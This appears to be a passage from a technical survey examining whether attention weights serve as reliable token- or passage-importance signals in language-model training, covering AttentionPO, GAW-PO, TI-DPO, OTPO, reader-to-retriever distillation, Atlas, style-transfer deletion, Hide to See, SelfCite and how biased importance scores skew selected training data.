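Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, study how widely each token spreads its attention. They measure this with normalised entropy, which is also part of the TRIM selector's saliency score. The entropy is 0 when all of a token's attention goes to one position and 1 when the attention is spread evenly.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and restricted the updates to different fifths of the tokens. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

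| Tokens that get updates | Average |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 33.7 |
| Most focused 20% | 31.7 |
| Most diffuse 20% | 22.1 |
| All, with weights that shift from focused to diffuse | 37.2 |
| All, with weights that shift from diffuse to focused | 36.9 |

Using a random fifth of the tokens worked almost as well as using all of them. Reasoning training can therefore work well even when the tokens are poorly chosen, so a pipeline that keeps only the tokens it rates as important may get good results even if its ratings are worthless. The random fifth also worked better than the fifth with the most focused attention, which counts against treating focused attention as a sign of importance, as TRIM does.

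Training on the most diffuse tokens alone was unstable, and five of eight runs collapsed. The three that did not collapse scored 12.3% on the hardest benchmark, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens, so the diffuse tokens may help with difficult problems. Three successful runs out of eight are not enough to establish that, and Li, Wu and colleagues treat the runs only as a diagnostic.

Changing the weights gradually worked better than removing tokens. The main schedule, which emphasises focused tokens early in training and diffuse ones later, raised the average by 2.8 points. Taking the entropy from an early layer instead of a middle one raised the average slightly more, to 37.4. The opposite schedule gained nearly as much as the main one, 2.5 points. On the hardest benchmark the main schedule scored 9.8% and the reverse 3.8%, but the reverse did better on the other three. Emphasising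 focused tokens throughout training left the average at 34.3, no better than equal weights, although one would expect it to help if focused attention marked the tokens most worth learning from. Li, Wu and colleagues recommend attention entropy only as a description of how a token gathers its context, not "as a standalone token importance score".

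## Weighting tokens in preference training by attention

Attention Based Credit divides each response's reward among its tokens without changing the total. AttentionPO, which Huang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead puts attention weights into the DPO loss. The total is no longer fixed, so the weights also change which model is optimal.

### From a verdict to token weights

For each preference pair, AttentionPO gives the model the prompt and both responses, without the preference label, and has it pick the better response by answering with a single token, "A" or "B". The method takes the last layer's attention weights from that answer token to every token of both responses and averages them over the heads. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the two results, because a model that judges pairs may favour one position. AttentionPO doesn't check the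 answer against the label, so the weights count just as much when the model picks the wrong response.

AttentionPO then rescales the weights on each response to sum to one. Suppose a response has five tokens with attention weights of 0.06, 0.01, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005, and the rest of the attention goes to other parts of the prompt. Rescaling gives 0.60, 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. The first token's large share is probably an attention sink, so AttentionPO resets it to an equal share, here 0.20, as it does in any response of at least five tokens. The other four weights double to 0.20, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10 to fill the remaining 0.80.

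Let $a_t$ be the final weight of token *t* and $|y|$ the number of tokens in response *y*. With $\rho_t$ as the token's log ratio, as before, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta \Big[ |y_w| \sum_{t \in y_w} a_t \rho_t - |y_l| \sum_{t \in y_l} a_t \rho_t \Big] \Big)$$

Each log ratio is now multiplied by a coefficient $|y| a_t$, which is the token's weight divided by an equal share, $1/|y|$. In the example, the coefficients are 1, 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If every weight is $1/|y|$, every coefficient is 1 and the loss is plain DPO.

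None of the coefficients can be negative, so if the verdict token attends strongly to a factual error in the preferred response, the loss pushes up the probability of that error more strongly than plain DPO would.

### A different target

Suppose a preferred response has two tokens with coefficients of 1.8 and 0.2. Training raises the first token's log ratio to 1 and lowers the second's to −1. The whole response is then as probable as under the reference model, so plain DPO gives it a total of 0. The weighted loss gives it 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which counts as a clear improvement. Training can therefore lower the weighted loss without making the preferred response any more likely.

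Huang and colleagues derive their loss from a version of the RLHF objective in which the penalty for leaving the reference model uses the same token weights. The penalty is therefore larger for changing a token with a higher weight. They argue that important tokens dominate the reward and so need stricter limits, though they accept that this seems backwards. The gradient on a token with a coefficient of 33 is larger at first, but the token needs only 1/33 of the usual change in log ratio to produce the same margin.

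The derivation only approximates the best model under this objective, since the exact solution is intractable. Huang and colleagues bound the error using total variation, a distance between probability distributions that can't exceed 1. Their bound grows with the largest deviation of any coefficient from 1. If coefficients reach 33, responses average 269 tokens and no log ratio is larger than 0.01, the bound is about 19, so it puts no useful limit on the error when the weights are this uneven, as they may be here.

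### Results against plain DPO

The main experiments start from two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations and the other Meta's finished Instruct model. Another experiment uses an SFT version of Mistral-7B. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of wins. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled version, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers. MT-Bench grades responses from 1 to 10.

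| Benchmark | Llama SFT: DPO | Llama SFT: AttentionPO | Llama Instruct: DPO | Llama Instruct: AttentionPO | Mistral SFT: DPO | Mistral SFT: AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 22.88 | 21.55 | 49.02 | 60.77 | 18.56 | 22.39 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 17.70 | 20.23 | 44.72 | 58.29 | 14.62 | 19.47 |
| MT-Bench | 6.54 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 7.19 | 5.85 | 5.36 |
| Arena-Hard | 38.54 | 49.72 | 53.98 | 52.06 | 12.45 | 13.88 |

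Raw AlpacaEval was the only score that AttentionPO improved on all three models. With the Instruct model, it gained nearly 12 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval but lost about 2 on Arena-Hard. With the Llama SFT model, it gained 11 points on Arena-Hard but lost slightly on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Three rounds of evaluation confirmed AttentionPO's loss on Arena-Hard, where the Instruct model averaged 52.30 with AttentionPO and 55.32 with DPO. All three rounds tested the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Longer answers don't explain the gains on the Instruct model, whose Arena-Hard responses averaged 553 tokens with AttentionPO and 533 with DPO.

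Training settings might explain some of the differences in results between AttentionPO and DPO. Huang and colleagues trained the AttentionPO models themselves and chose the best of four values of $\beta$. For the DPO baseline on the Llama models, they used models that another team had trained with its own settings. The fair comparison would be to run their own code with every coefficient set to 1, but they don't report that run.

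### Changing where the weights come from

Several more runs on the Instruct model each change one part of the method. The run in the last row uses attention weights from the weaker Llama SFT model.

| Weights | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.98 | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 |
| AttentionPO | 52.06 | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 |
| Attention rollout | 48.23 | 54.84 | 54.87 | 6.71 |
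| First token not reset | 51.64 | 61.14 | 57.27 | 6.93 |
| Length multiplier removed | 44.59 | 62.00 | 55.69 | 6.79 |
| Scores stated in words | 61.41 | 57.95 | 57.76 | 6.89 |
| Attention from the SFT model | 45.71 | 48.54 | 44.67 | 6.99 |

The best evidence that the choice of weights matters comes from training one model with another's attention weights. With the SFT model's weights, the Instruct model scored 12 points lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 6 lower on Arena-Hard than with its own, and overall did worse than with plain DPO. Uneven weights are therefore not enough to produce AttentionPO's gains. The SFT model improved with the Instruct model's weights, from 21.55 to 26.97 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and from 49.72 to 58.21 on Arena-Hard. But the two models' weights may differ in how concentrated they are as well as in which tokens they favor, so borrowing may change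 both.

Other runs suggest that the exact placement matters less. Without the reset, the first token takes about 8.25% of the weight, nearly 30 times an equal share at the average length of 357 tokens. Huang and colleagues found that first tokens usually belong to unimportant opening phrases. Yet leaving out the reset made little difference on three of the four measures and lowered MT-Bench by 0.26. They write that this version did worse on every benchmark, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval score was slightly higher.

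They also read the weights from layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. The last layer did best, and the first also did better than the middle ones. The first layer's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weights reflect a judgment of quality because, as with *LongAttn*, that layer's attention doesn't depend on context. The verdict token would attend to "Paris" equally whether it was the right answer or a mistake. Rollout combines all the layers, including the middle ones, which may be why it did worse than the last layer alone.

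In the version with weights stated in words, the model split each response into short parts and scored each part's importance from 1 to 5. Training with these scores raised the Arena-Hard score to 61.41, more than 9 points above AttentionPO and 7 above plain DPO, although the results were slightly behind AttentionPO on the other measures. The model often failed to reproduce the response accurately while scoring it, so Huang and colleagues removed those examples, which left 10,111 of about 60,000. They trained on these for up to five epochs (passes through the data) instead of one. The improvement may therefore come from the selection of examples or the repetition. It may also come from milder weights, since scores from 1 to 5 would make one token count at most five times as much as another. Training AttentionPO on the same 10,111 examples for the same number of epochs would show whether the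 stated scores are better than attention.

### The most heavily weighted words

Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average weights, counting only tokens that occur at least 100 times. In the SFT model's preferred responses, the list includes "True" (0.124), "Neutral" (0.118), "POS" (0.115), "False" (0.102), "No" (0.099), "Negative" (0.079) and "Yes" (0.059). They note that most of these words express a binary judgment. The Instruct model's list also includes parts of negations, such as "doesn" and "wouldn".

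One explanation is that the verdict token attends to words that resemble a verdict. The token states a choice between two options, as "True" and "No" do in a response. The weights would then reflect similarity between words, and training would concentrate on "True" even where the quality of the response depended on the reasoning around it.

Another possibility is that these words appear in short answers. Weights sum to one within each response, so the average weight in an eight-token answer is 0.125, almost exactly the figure for "True". Labels such as "Neutral" and "POS" are typical of classification tasks, where responses may be a few tokens long. The reset adds to this effect, because if "True" opens an eight-token response, its weight is 0.125 whatever the model attended to.

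The highest average in the table, 0.82 for "Ye" in the SFT model's rejected responses, also suggests short answers. The reset limits a first token to 0.20 in any response of five or more tokens, so if "Ye" always comes first, more than three quarters of its occurrences must be in responses of fewer than five tokens. Short answers are a weaker explanation for "Doesn". Its average of 0.064 in the Instruct model's preferred responses would be an equal share only in a response of about 16 tokens, and negations also occur in long answers.

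The two explanations have different consequences for training. A weight of 0.125 in an eight-token answer gives a coefficient of 1, the same as in plain DPO, so short answers could make up the whole table without distorting the loss. The same weight in a 269-token answer gives a coefficient of about 34.

To separate these explanations, one would need the coefficient $|y| a_t$ for every occurrence of a token, along with its position and the length of the response. The analysis should leave out first tokens that the method has reset, and compare "True" with other words at similar positions in responses of similar length. Coefficients near 1 would support the short-answer explanation. Coefficients well above 1 in long responses would mean that the verdict token attends more strongly to such words. One could then ask the model which response is longer instead of which is better. If "True" and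 "No" still got high weights, the attention would have little to do with quality.

The same problem affects the figures for how uneven the weights are. In the SFT model's preferred responses, the largest weight averages 0.124 and the length averages 269 tokens, which makes the largest weight roughly 33 times an equal share. But multiplying these averages can overstate the ratio, because short responses raise the average weight while long ones raise the average length. Suppose half the responses have 10 tokens and a largest weight of 0.20, while the other half have 528 tokens and a largest weight of 0.048. The averages are still 0.124 and 269, but the largest weights are 2 and about 25 times an equal share, or 14 times on average. The true figure for AttentionPO may be well below 33, though it is probably still large.

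Huang and colleagues cite the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and write that they "do not explicitly assume the interpretability of attentions". They justify the method by its benchmark scores instead.

### Gradient alignment

A rejected response often contains correct facts or calculations, and plain DPO makes these less likely along with the mistakes. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) ask how penalising a token would affect the model's ability to produce the preferred response.

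For each rejected token, they calculate $g_t$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. This is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the token more likely. They compare it with the corresponding direction for the preferred response, $g_{\text{pair}}$, and with the average direction for all preferred responses in the dataset, $g_{\text{all}}$:

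$$s_t = \max\big( g_t \cdot g_{\text{pair}}, \ g_t \cdot g_{\text{all}} \big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\Big( - \frac{s_t}{\max_u |s_u|} \Big)$$

A high $s_t$ means that penalising the token would also work against preferred responses, so the token gets a smaller coefficient $w_t$. Tokens in the preferred response keep a coefficient of 1. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the other coefficients range only from 0.27 to 0.73. This makes the weights far more even than AttentionPO's.

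In the paper's examples, a token's coefficient depends on context. In one example, the prompt requires a list of drug combinations with no other text. The rejected response opens with a code-block marker, which breaks this rule and gets a large coefficient. The same marker gets a small coefficient in a response to another prompt that has no such rule.

This method estimates the effect on training directly, so it doesn't have to assume that whatever determines a scoring model's output is worth training on. That takes more computation (63 GPU hours for about 209,000 pairs, compared with 40 for one training run), even though Dutulescu and colleagues calculate the gradients only for a small set of added parameters that stand in for the full model. They also acknowledge that their weighted loss is a substitute for the exact DPO objective, not a reformulation of it.

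At a $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99% on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and knowledge, compared with 41.02% for DPO, but its learning rate was five times as high. The tests at lower $\beta$, where the model can move further from the reference model, used the same learning rate for both methods. At a $\beta$ of 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached 47.82%.

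Dutulescu and colleagues ran two controls at that setting. The first gave every rejected token a coefficient of 0.489, the average of the learned ones, and scored 45.73%, so most of the protection against collapse came from penalising rejected responses less overall. Choosing the right tokens added about 2 points. More than half of that gain came from the programming benchmark HumanEval+, where the learned coefficients scored 75.35% and the uniform one 62.40%. On the other ten benchmarks, the learned coefficients led by an average of 1.0 point. The second control used random coefficients between 0 and 1 and averaged 44.46%. These vary more widely than the learned ones, which may have lowered the score.

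### Gradient norms

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also uses gradients, but for a different purpose. Its method, TI-DPO, measures how sensitive the model's top prediction for the token at the end of the response is to the embedding of each earlier token. That prediction may well be a full stop or an end marker, so the gradient may not reflect why anyone preferred the response. TI-DPO mixes these scores with a bell curve that favours the middle of the response, and adds a second loss that pulls the model's own responses towards the preferred one.

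The bell curve does nearly as well without the gradients as with them. On GSM8K, the curve alone scored 79.8, the gradients alone 80.2, and the main mixture of the two 81.0. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the scores were 80.8, 81.0 and 81.9. The proof that TI-DPO beats DPO assumes that tokens with no effect on the reward get weights close to zero, an assumption that itself needs testing.

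Outside tests found no advantage over plain DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues measured 40.91% for TI-DPO without its second loss, below DPO's 41.02%. Huang and colleagues got 35.41 on length-controlled AlpacaEval with the Instruct model, compared with 49.02 for DPO and 33.60 before any preference training.

### Distances between hidden states

OTPO gives more weight to tokens that resemble something in the other response. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, reason that if two answers share a passage, it probably addresses the question. They measure the distance between the last-layer vectors of every pair of tokens, one from each response. An optimal transport algorithm, which finds the least costly way to match two distributions, then assigns each pair an amount $\Gamma_{ij}$. The weight of token *i* in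 the preferred response is its total over all the tokens *j* in the rejected one:

$$w_i = \sum_j \Gamma_{ij}$$

GAW-PO is based on nearly the opposite idea. When a rejected response shares a correct statement with the preferred one, OTPO tends to penalise that statement more, while GAW-PO tends to penalise it less. Both methods reportedly improve on DPO, so the improvements alone don't establish which idea about importance is right.

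OTPO also makes the two responses' weights add up to the same total, the length of the shorter response. On length-controlled AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 48.14, equal weights with matching totals scored 52.60, and full OTPO scored 53.37. Matching the totals therefore accounts for about 85% of OTPO's gain over DPO. When each response's weights instead added up to its own length, as in AttentionPO, OTPO scored only 48.51.

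Li and colleagues also compared their weights with a reward model's leave-one-out scores and attention. They report a correlation of 0.76 with the leave-one-out scores. The reward model's attention agreed most with their weights in the middle layers, which were the layers that worked worst for AttentionPO. The two studies used different models and criteria, but together they give no reason to expect that the layer that best matches another importance measure will be the best one for training.

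### The missing shuffled control

None of the four papers includes a shuffled control, but three have weaker controls. The TI-DPO figures below are averages over six groups of abilities. The random entry for OTPO comes from SamPO, a method that keeps a random selection of tokens from the longer response so that both responses count equally.

| Method | Learned weights | Equal weights | Random weights or tokens |
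|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
| TI-DPO | 60.7 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| OTPO | 53.37 | 52.60 | 52.17 |
| AttentionPO | 60.77 | not tested | not tested |

In all three methods with controls, random choices did worse than equal weights and learned weights did better than both, so informative weights can evidently help. The AttentionPO paper, however, doesn't test equal, random or shuffled weights under its own training settings, in either the main experiments or the appendices. A shuffled control would take one more training run of about 2,000 steps and no new attention weights. It should leave the reset first token in place and shuffle the other tokens' weights within each response, so that the coefficients stay as uneven as before and only their positions change.

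## Making labels and edited inputs from attention

Some pipelines use attention to create or edit training data, by labeling passages as useful, deleting words from sentences, or hiding part of a text from the model being trained. Researchers could test attention directly in these pipelines by replacing it with an ablation score, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the trained models. Such comparisons are rare, and the best one comes from training search models.

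### Labels for a search model

Many question-answering systems pair a retriever, which finds passages in a large collection such as Wikipedia, with a reader, which writes an answer from them. Training a retriever normally requires questions for which people have marked the right passages. A shortcut is to accept any passage that contains the answer, but such a passage may not support it. For example, "Ada Lovelace died in 1852 in London" contains the answer to "where was Ada Lovelace born?" but gives only her place of death.

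*Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) used the reader's attention as the label instead. The reader encodes each passage separately, together with the question, and then attends to all the passages as it writes the answer. For each passage, the method averages the query-key dot products at the position that produces the first answer token, over the passage's tokens and all heads and layers. A softmax over the passages turns these averages into shares, and the retriever learns to match them. Strictly, these labels don't come from attention weights, because the method applies the softmax over passages rather than tokens.

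Before training anything, Izacard and Grave ran a sufficiency test, checking whether the reader could answer questions from only the passages it attended to most. The reader answered 48.2% of questions exactly right with 100 passages, 46.8% with the ten that attention ranked highest, and 42.9% with the ten that an existing retriever ranked highest.

Training on the labels also improved retrieval. On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, keyword search found a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 59.3% of questions. A retriever trained on attention labels did so for 76.4% after one round of training and 80.4% after two. Izacard and Grave also tried six ways of aggregating the attention scores, and the reader's accuracy varied only from 45.8% to 46.8%.

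This setting suits attention. The reader encodes each passage separately, so a passage gains no built-in advantage from coming first. Averaging attention over a whole passage also evens out errors on single tokens. *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026) lists reader attention as one of several substitutes for marked passages, alongside another model's scores and data written by language models.

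### Swapping attention for ablation

In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) compared attention with three other labels in one pipeline. They trained a retriever together with a 3-billion-parameter reader that received 20 passages at a time. Their attention score multiplies each weight by the length of the token's value vector, so it already includes one of the corrections for attention sinks.

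Two of the other labels measure how probable the correct answer *a* to question *q* is when the reader sees different passages. One uses each passage $d_k$ alone, and the other leaves that passage out of the full set $D$:

$$p_k^{\text{alone}} \propto p(a \mid d_k, q), \qquad p_k^{\text{left out}} \propto \frac{1}{p(a \mid D \setminus d_k, \, q)}$$

Suppose two passages both state the answer and a third is irrelevant. The answer has a probability of 0.8 given either good passage alone and 0.1 given the irrelevant one, so the single-passage labels are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Leaving out any one passage keeps the probability at 0.8, so the leave-one-out labels are one third each and don't distinguish the good passages from the irrelevant one. Leave-one-out does better when an answer needs facts from two passages, since neither is enough alone. The remaining method, EMDR², trains the retriever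 to give higher probability to passages that make the correct answer likely.

The table shows the loss on the pre-training task (lower is better) and scores after fine-tuning on 64 or 1,024 examples. The averages cover NaturalQuestions, a dialogue task and a fact-checking task. In the first row, the retriever stayed fixed during pre-training.

| Label for the retriever | Pre-training loss | NaturalQuestions, 64 | NaturalQuestions, 1,024 | Average, 64 | Average, 1,024 |
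|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed retriever) | 0.823 | 39.9 | 45.3 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Attention | 0.780 | 40.9 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| EMDR² | 0.783 | 43.3 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Single passage | 0.783 | 45.0 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.766 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 43.7 | 50.8 |

Izacard and colleagues found no significant systematic difference between the four labels. On the pre-training loss, all four clearly beat the fixed retriever, and attention did about as well as the single-passage label and slightly worse than leave-one-out. This is fair evidence that attention can provide useful labels here.

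The fine-tuned scores are less informative. With 1,024 examples, the fixed retriever did as well as the trained ones, so this test can hardly be used to distinguish a good label from a useless one. With 64 examples, attention came last of the four, 2.7 points behind the single-passage label and 0.7 behind leave-one-out. But each setting has only one figure, and the order isn't stable. On NaturalQuestions, the single-passage label led attention by 4.1 points with 64 examples but trailed it by 1.3 with 1,024.

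Izacard and colleagues chose the single-passage label for their final models. They found it more stable than attention or EMDR², and it takes less computation than leave-one-out, which runs the reader's decoder 20 times for each question, on 19 passages each time.

### When the reader is weak

Attention labels can also ruin a retriever. *Unveiling the Magic* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) used Falcon-1b, a small text-generating model, as the reader and gave it five passages per question. In one run, they trained the untuned reader and the retriever together. In another, they first fine-tuned the reader on question answering, then used its attention to train the retriever. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the five passages contains the answer.

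| Source of the labels | Hit rate, NaturalQuestions | Hit rate, TriviaQA | Exact answers, NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original retriever, tuned reader) | 39.1% | 51.6% | 31.8% |
| Attention of the tuned reader | 64.5% | 64.3% | 35.2% |
| Attention of the untuned reader | 3.0% | 2.2% | 27.2% |

The errors in the untuned reader's attention clearly did not average out during training. They probably compounded, because bad labels lead the retriever to worse passages, and the reader then learns from those passages and produces worse labels. However, the two runs differ in more than reader quality, since only one trained both models together from the start. *Atlas* also trained its reader and retriever together, starting from a general language model, and its attention labels didn't cause a collapse.

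One weakness of attention labels is that they needn't depend on the correct answer. Izacard and Grave's method takes the scores from a position before the reader has received any of the answer. If the reader is about to answer wrongly, its attention may give high scores to the passages that led to the mistake. The single-passage and leave-one-out labels measure the probability of the correct answer, so they might work better with a weak reader, but Li and colleagues didn't test them in the run that failed.

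Li and colleagues propose low attention to tokens that resemble the answer as a warning sign. On NaturalQuestions, average attention to the 5% of tokens closest to the answer fell from 0.039 to 0.017 in the failed run and reached 0.066 in the successful one. On TriviaQA, however, it rose slightly in the failed run, from 0.032 to 0.035, although the retriever collapsed just as badly. Measuring the hit rate directly would have been a safer check.

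### Deleting the most attended words

Text style transfer rewrites a sentence in another style, such as turning a positive review into a negative one, while keeping its content. Few datasets contain the same sentence in both styles, so *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer* (Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran, 2019) makes training pairs by deleting words. From "The restaurant was big and spacious", the method would remove "big" and "spacious". The remaining words and the label "positive" become the input, and the original sentence is the target output. After training, the model gets the same kind of input with the label "negative".

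They found the style words using the attention of a BERT classifier, and they used ablation to decide which head to trust. For every head, they deleted the words with the most attention and ran the classifier on the shortened sentence $x'$. With two styles, $s$ and $s'$, they then computed

$$z = \frac{p(s \mid x') + \lambda}{p(s' \mid x') + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small smoothing constant. Ignoring $\lambda$, a classifier that is still 95% sure of the style gives a $z$ of 19, and one that is only 60% sure gives 1.5. They kept the head with the lowest average on a validation set. This resembles AT2, which also learns from ablations which heads to trust, but here a single head gets all the weight.

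Human annotators checked 200 sentences and found that the method had removed every style word in 89% of them and wrongly removed other words in 12%. For an earlier deletion method by Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), the figures were 67% and over 29%. Human judgment is a reasonable standard, since the aim is to remove what a reader would recognise as style. But Sudhakar and colleagues didn't compare their chosen head with an average over heads or with scores from deleting one word at a time, so the improvement could come from using BERT.

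*Stable Style Transformer* (2020) scores each word by how much deleting it changes the classifier's probability of the style. It avoids attention scores because they restrict the choice of classifier and because it is unclear whether they are proportional to style. Scoring a ten-word sentence by deletion takes only eleven runs of a small classifier, so using attention instead would save little computation. Like other leave-one-out scores, though, deletion scores can miss words whose style is also conveyed by other words in the sentence.

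### Hiding what the student attends to

In *Hide to See*, Yu, Nam and colleagues (2026) use attention to choose which information a model should learn to work without. They train a small vision-language model, the student, to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one, the teacher. They argue that a student can often predict the teacher's next word from the words before it, and so learns to neglect the image. The *HiddenCut* method (2021) similarly masked the internal representations of highly attended spans while fine-tuning text models.

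Each training step starts with an ordinary pass through the student to read its attention, averaged over the layers. For the token at position *n*, let $\bar{a}_{n,j}$ be the share of attention on earlier reasoning token *j*, rescaled so that the shares of all earlier reasoning tokens sum to one. The method masks the most attended tokens, in order, until the masked set $S_n$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j \in S_n} \bar{a}_{n,j} \ge \rho_n$$

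If the largest shares are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 and $\rho_n$ is 0.4, the method masks two tokens. The threshold $\rho_n$ varies between 0.3 and 0.5, and is higher where the student already imitates the teacher easily. The token immediately before position *n* always stays visible. The student then makes a second pass with the mask and learns to match the predictions of the teacher, whose input is unmasked.

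The paper includes a random control, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student. The table gives average accuracy on seven visual reasoning benchmarks.

| Earlier reasoning tokens masked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.26 |
| Lowest attention | 37.29 |
| Middle attention | 38.84 |
| Random | 42.71 |
| Highest attention | 47.34 |
| Highest attention, same tokens at every position | 41.73 |

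Random masking gained 4.45 points, about half of the full method's 9.08. Using attention to choose which tokens to mask added the other 4.63, far more than the standard deviation of 0.23 over four runs of the full method. The choice has to be made separately for each position, because masking the same highly attended tokens for every position did worse than random masking.

Yu and colleagues don't state whether the runs masked equal amounts, so it is unclear how much of the 4.63 points comes from choosing the right tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 earlier tokens and ten of them share half the attention equally. Reaching a threshold of 0.4 takes 8 of the most attended tokens, about 400 random ones or nearly 800 of the least attended. Compared with masking the most attended tokens, random masking would hide far more text at the same threshold, or far less attention with the same number of tokens.

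The masked tokens also tend to be close to the current one. Masking random tokens at the same distances would show whether attention adds anything beyond recency. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, nor did they test choosing the tokens by ablation.

The evidence that the student makes more use of the image is partly circular, since it consists largely of higher attention to the image. On problems where the teacher's reasoning was shorter than 1,024 tokens, attention to the image was 2.9% lower than with ordinary training, yet accuracy rose by 7.55 points. Something other than visual attention must explain that gain. Blanking out the image and measuring the loss in accuracy would be a better test.

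### Citations from ablation

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, build preference pairs entirely from ablation. Their model answers questions about long documents and cites numbered sentences after each statement. For a statement *r*, a document $C$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, the reward adds the drop in log-probability when the cited sentences are removed to the change when only they remain. The term for the full document cancels:

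$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

If the statement has a probability of 0.5 given only the cited sentences and 0.05 given everything else, the reward is log 10, or about 2.3.

The model samples ten citations for each statement, of which about five are distinct, and the method keeps the one with the highest reward. Both responses in a pair contain the same statements, but the preferred response has the improved citations and the rejected response has the original ones. Chuang and colleagues trained on pairs from 2,000 questions using SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

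The starting model had 8 billion parameters and could already cite. GPT-4o judged whether its citations supported its statements, and the F1 score averaged 73.8 over five datasets. Choosing the best of the sampled citations raised the score to 77.5. Training on the pairs raised it to 77.9 without ablations at answering time, and doing both raised it to 79.1. Since GPT-4o judged support and not influence, the sentences that influenced the model must often have supported the statement too.

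A model can usually earn a very high reward by citing the whole document, because the reward then compares having all the text with having none. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude most citations longer than 384 tokens, and add random nearby sentences to rejected citations that are shorter than the preferred ones. On the HotpotQA dataset, training with this balancing raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5. Training without it lowered F1 to 60.5, so a faithful measure of influence can evidently still produce harmful training data.

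SelfCite's scoring takes about ten forward passes per statement, two for each distinct citation. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random ablations, scored 64.3 with 32 passes and 68.9 with 256. SelfCite needs fewer passes because it only ranks citations that the model proposes. Chuang and colleagues didn't try labels from attention, but they did use ContextCite to write 11,000 training examples from scratch, and the resulting model scored only 65.7.

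### How attention labels compare with ablation labels

The evidence that attention works as well as leave-one-out for making labels is thin and comes from *Atlas*. A retriever trained on attention scores corrected for value length did about as well as one trained on leave-one-out scores, but the choice of label made little difference on the tasks tested. Cheng and colleagues found that last-token attention did worse than leave-one-out at labeling evidence, although they didn't train new models on those labels.

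Leave-one-out needs few runs when a pipeline labels whole passages or short sentences, so a team has little reason not to compare its labels with attention-based ones on a sample of the team's own data before relying on attention for the rest.

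## How a wrong importance signal biases alignment data

Attention weights that accurately describe a scoring model are neither necessary nor sufficient for good training data. The quality of the data depends on whether what influences the scoring model is worth teaching to another model, and on whether errors in the weights average out over many examples.

### Random error and error tied to a feature

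Suppose the quality of examples in a pool is normally distributed, and a pipeline scores them for quality and keeps the top 10%. With a perfect score, the selected examples are on average 1.75 standard deviations better than the pool. If half of the score's variance is random noise, the advantage falls to 1.24. The pipeline then discards some good examples, but the noise doesn't favour any particular kind of text, and a larger pool can make up for the loss. Keeping the top 1.7% of a pool six times as large gives the same number of examples and brings the advantage back to 1.75.

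Random errors in token weights also waste data. If a random tenth of the tokens have a weight of 5.5 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the average weight is still 1, but a weighted average over these tokens is about as noisy as a plain average over 31% of them, assuming the tokens are independent.

An error tied to a feature changes what the data teach. Let $w_i$ be the weight of example *i*, and let $f_i$ be 1 if the example has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of the two is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Dividing by the average weight $\bar{w}$ gives the feature's share of the weighted data:

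$$\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \bar{f} + \frac{\text{Cov}(w, f)}{\bar{w}}$$

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for fine-tuning data. Selecting examples is the case where every weight is 1 or 0. The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more data of the same kind doesn't reduce the shift.

Suppose 20% of the examples in the pool have bulleted lists, which are unrelated to quality but raise a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation. Keeping the top 10% by score selects 18.2% of the examples with lists and 8.0% of the others. The selected examples with lists make up 0.20 × 0.182, or 3.6%, of the pool, which is about 36% of the selection. The formula gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.036 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.016, and dividing it by 0.10 gives an increase of 16 percentage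 points over the original 20%.

Keeping only the top 1% raises the share of lists to about 48%. The stricter cut-off that compensated for random noise therefore makes this bias worse.

The rule also applies to tokens. If a loss uses attention weights as coefficients, punctuation's share of the loss weight equals its share of the attention. Using attention from the ordinary classifiers that Mohankumar and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews would raise that share from about 11% to 28.6%.

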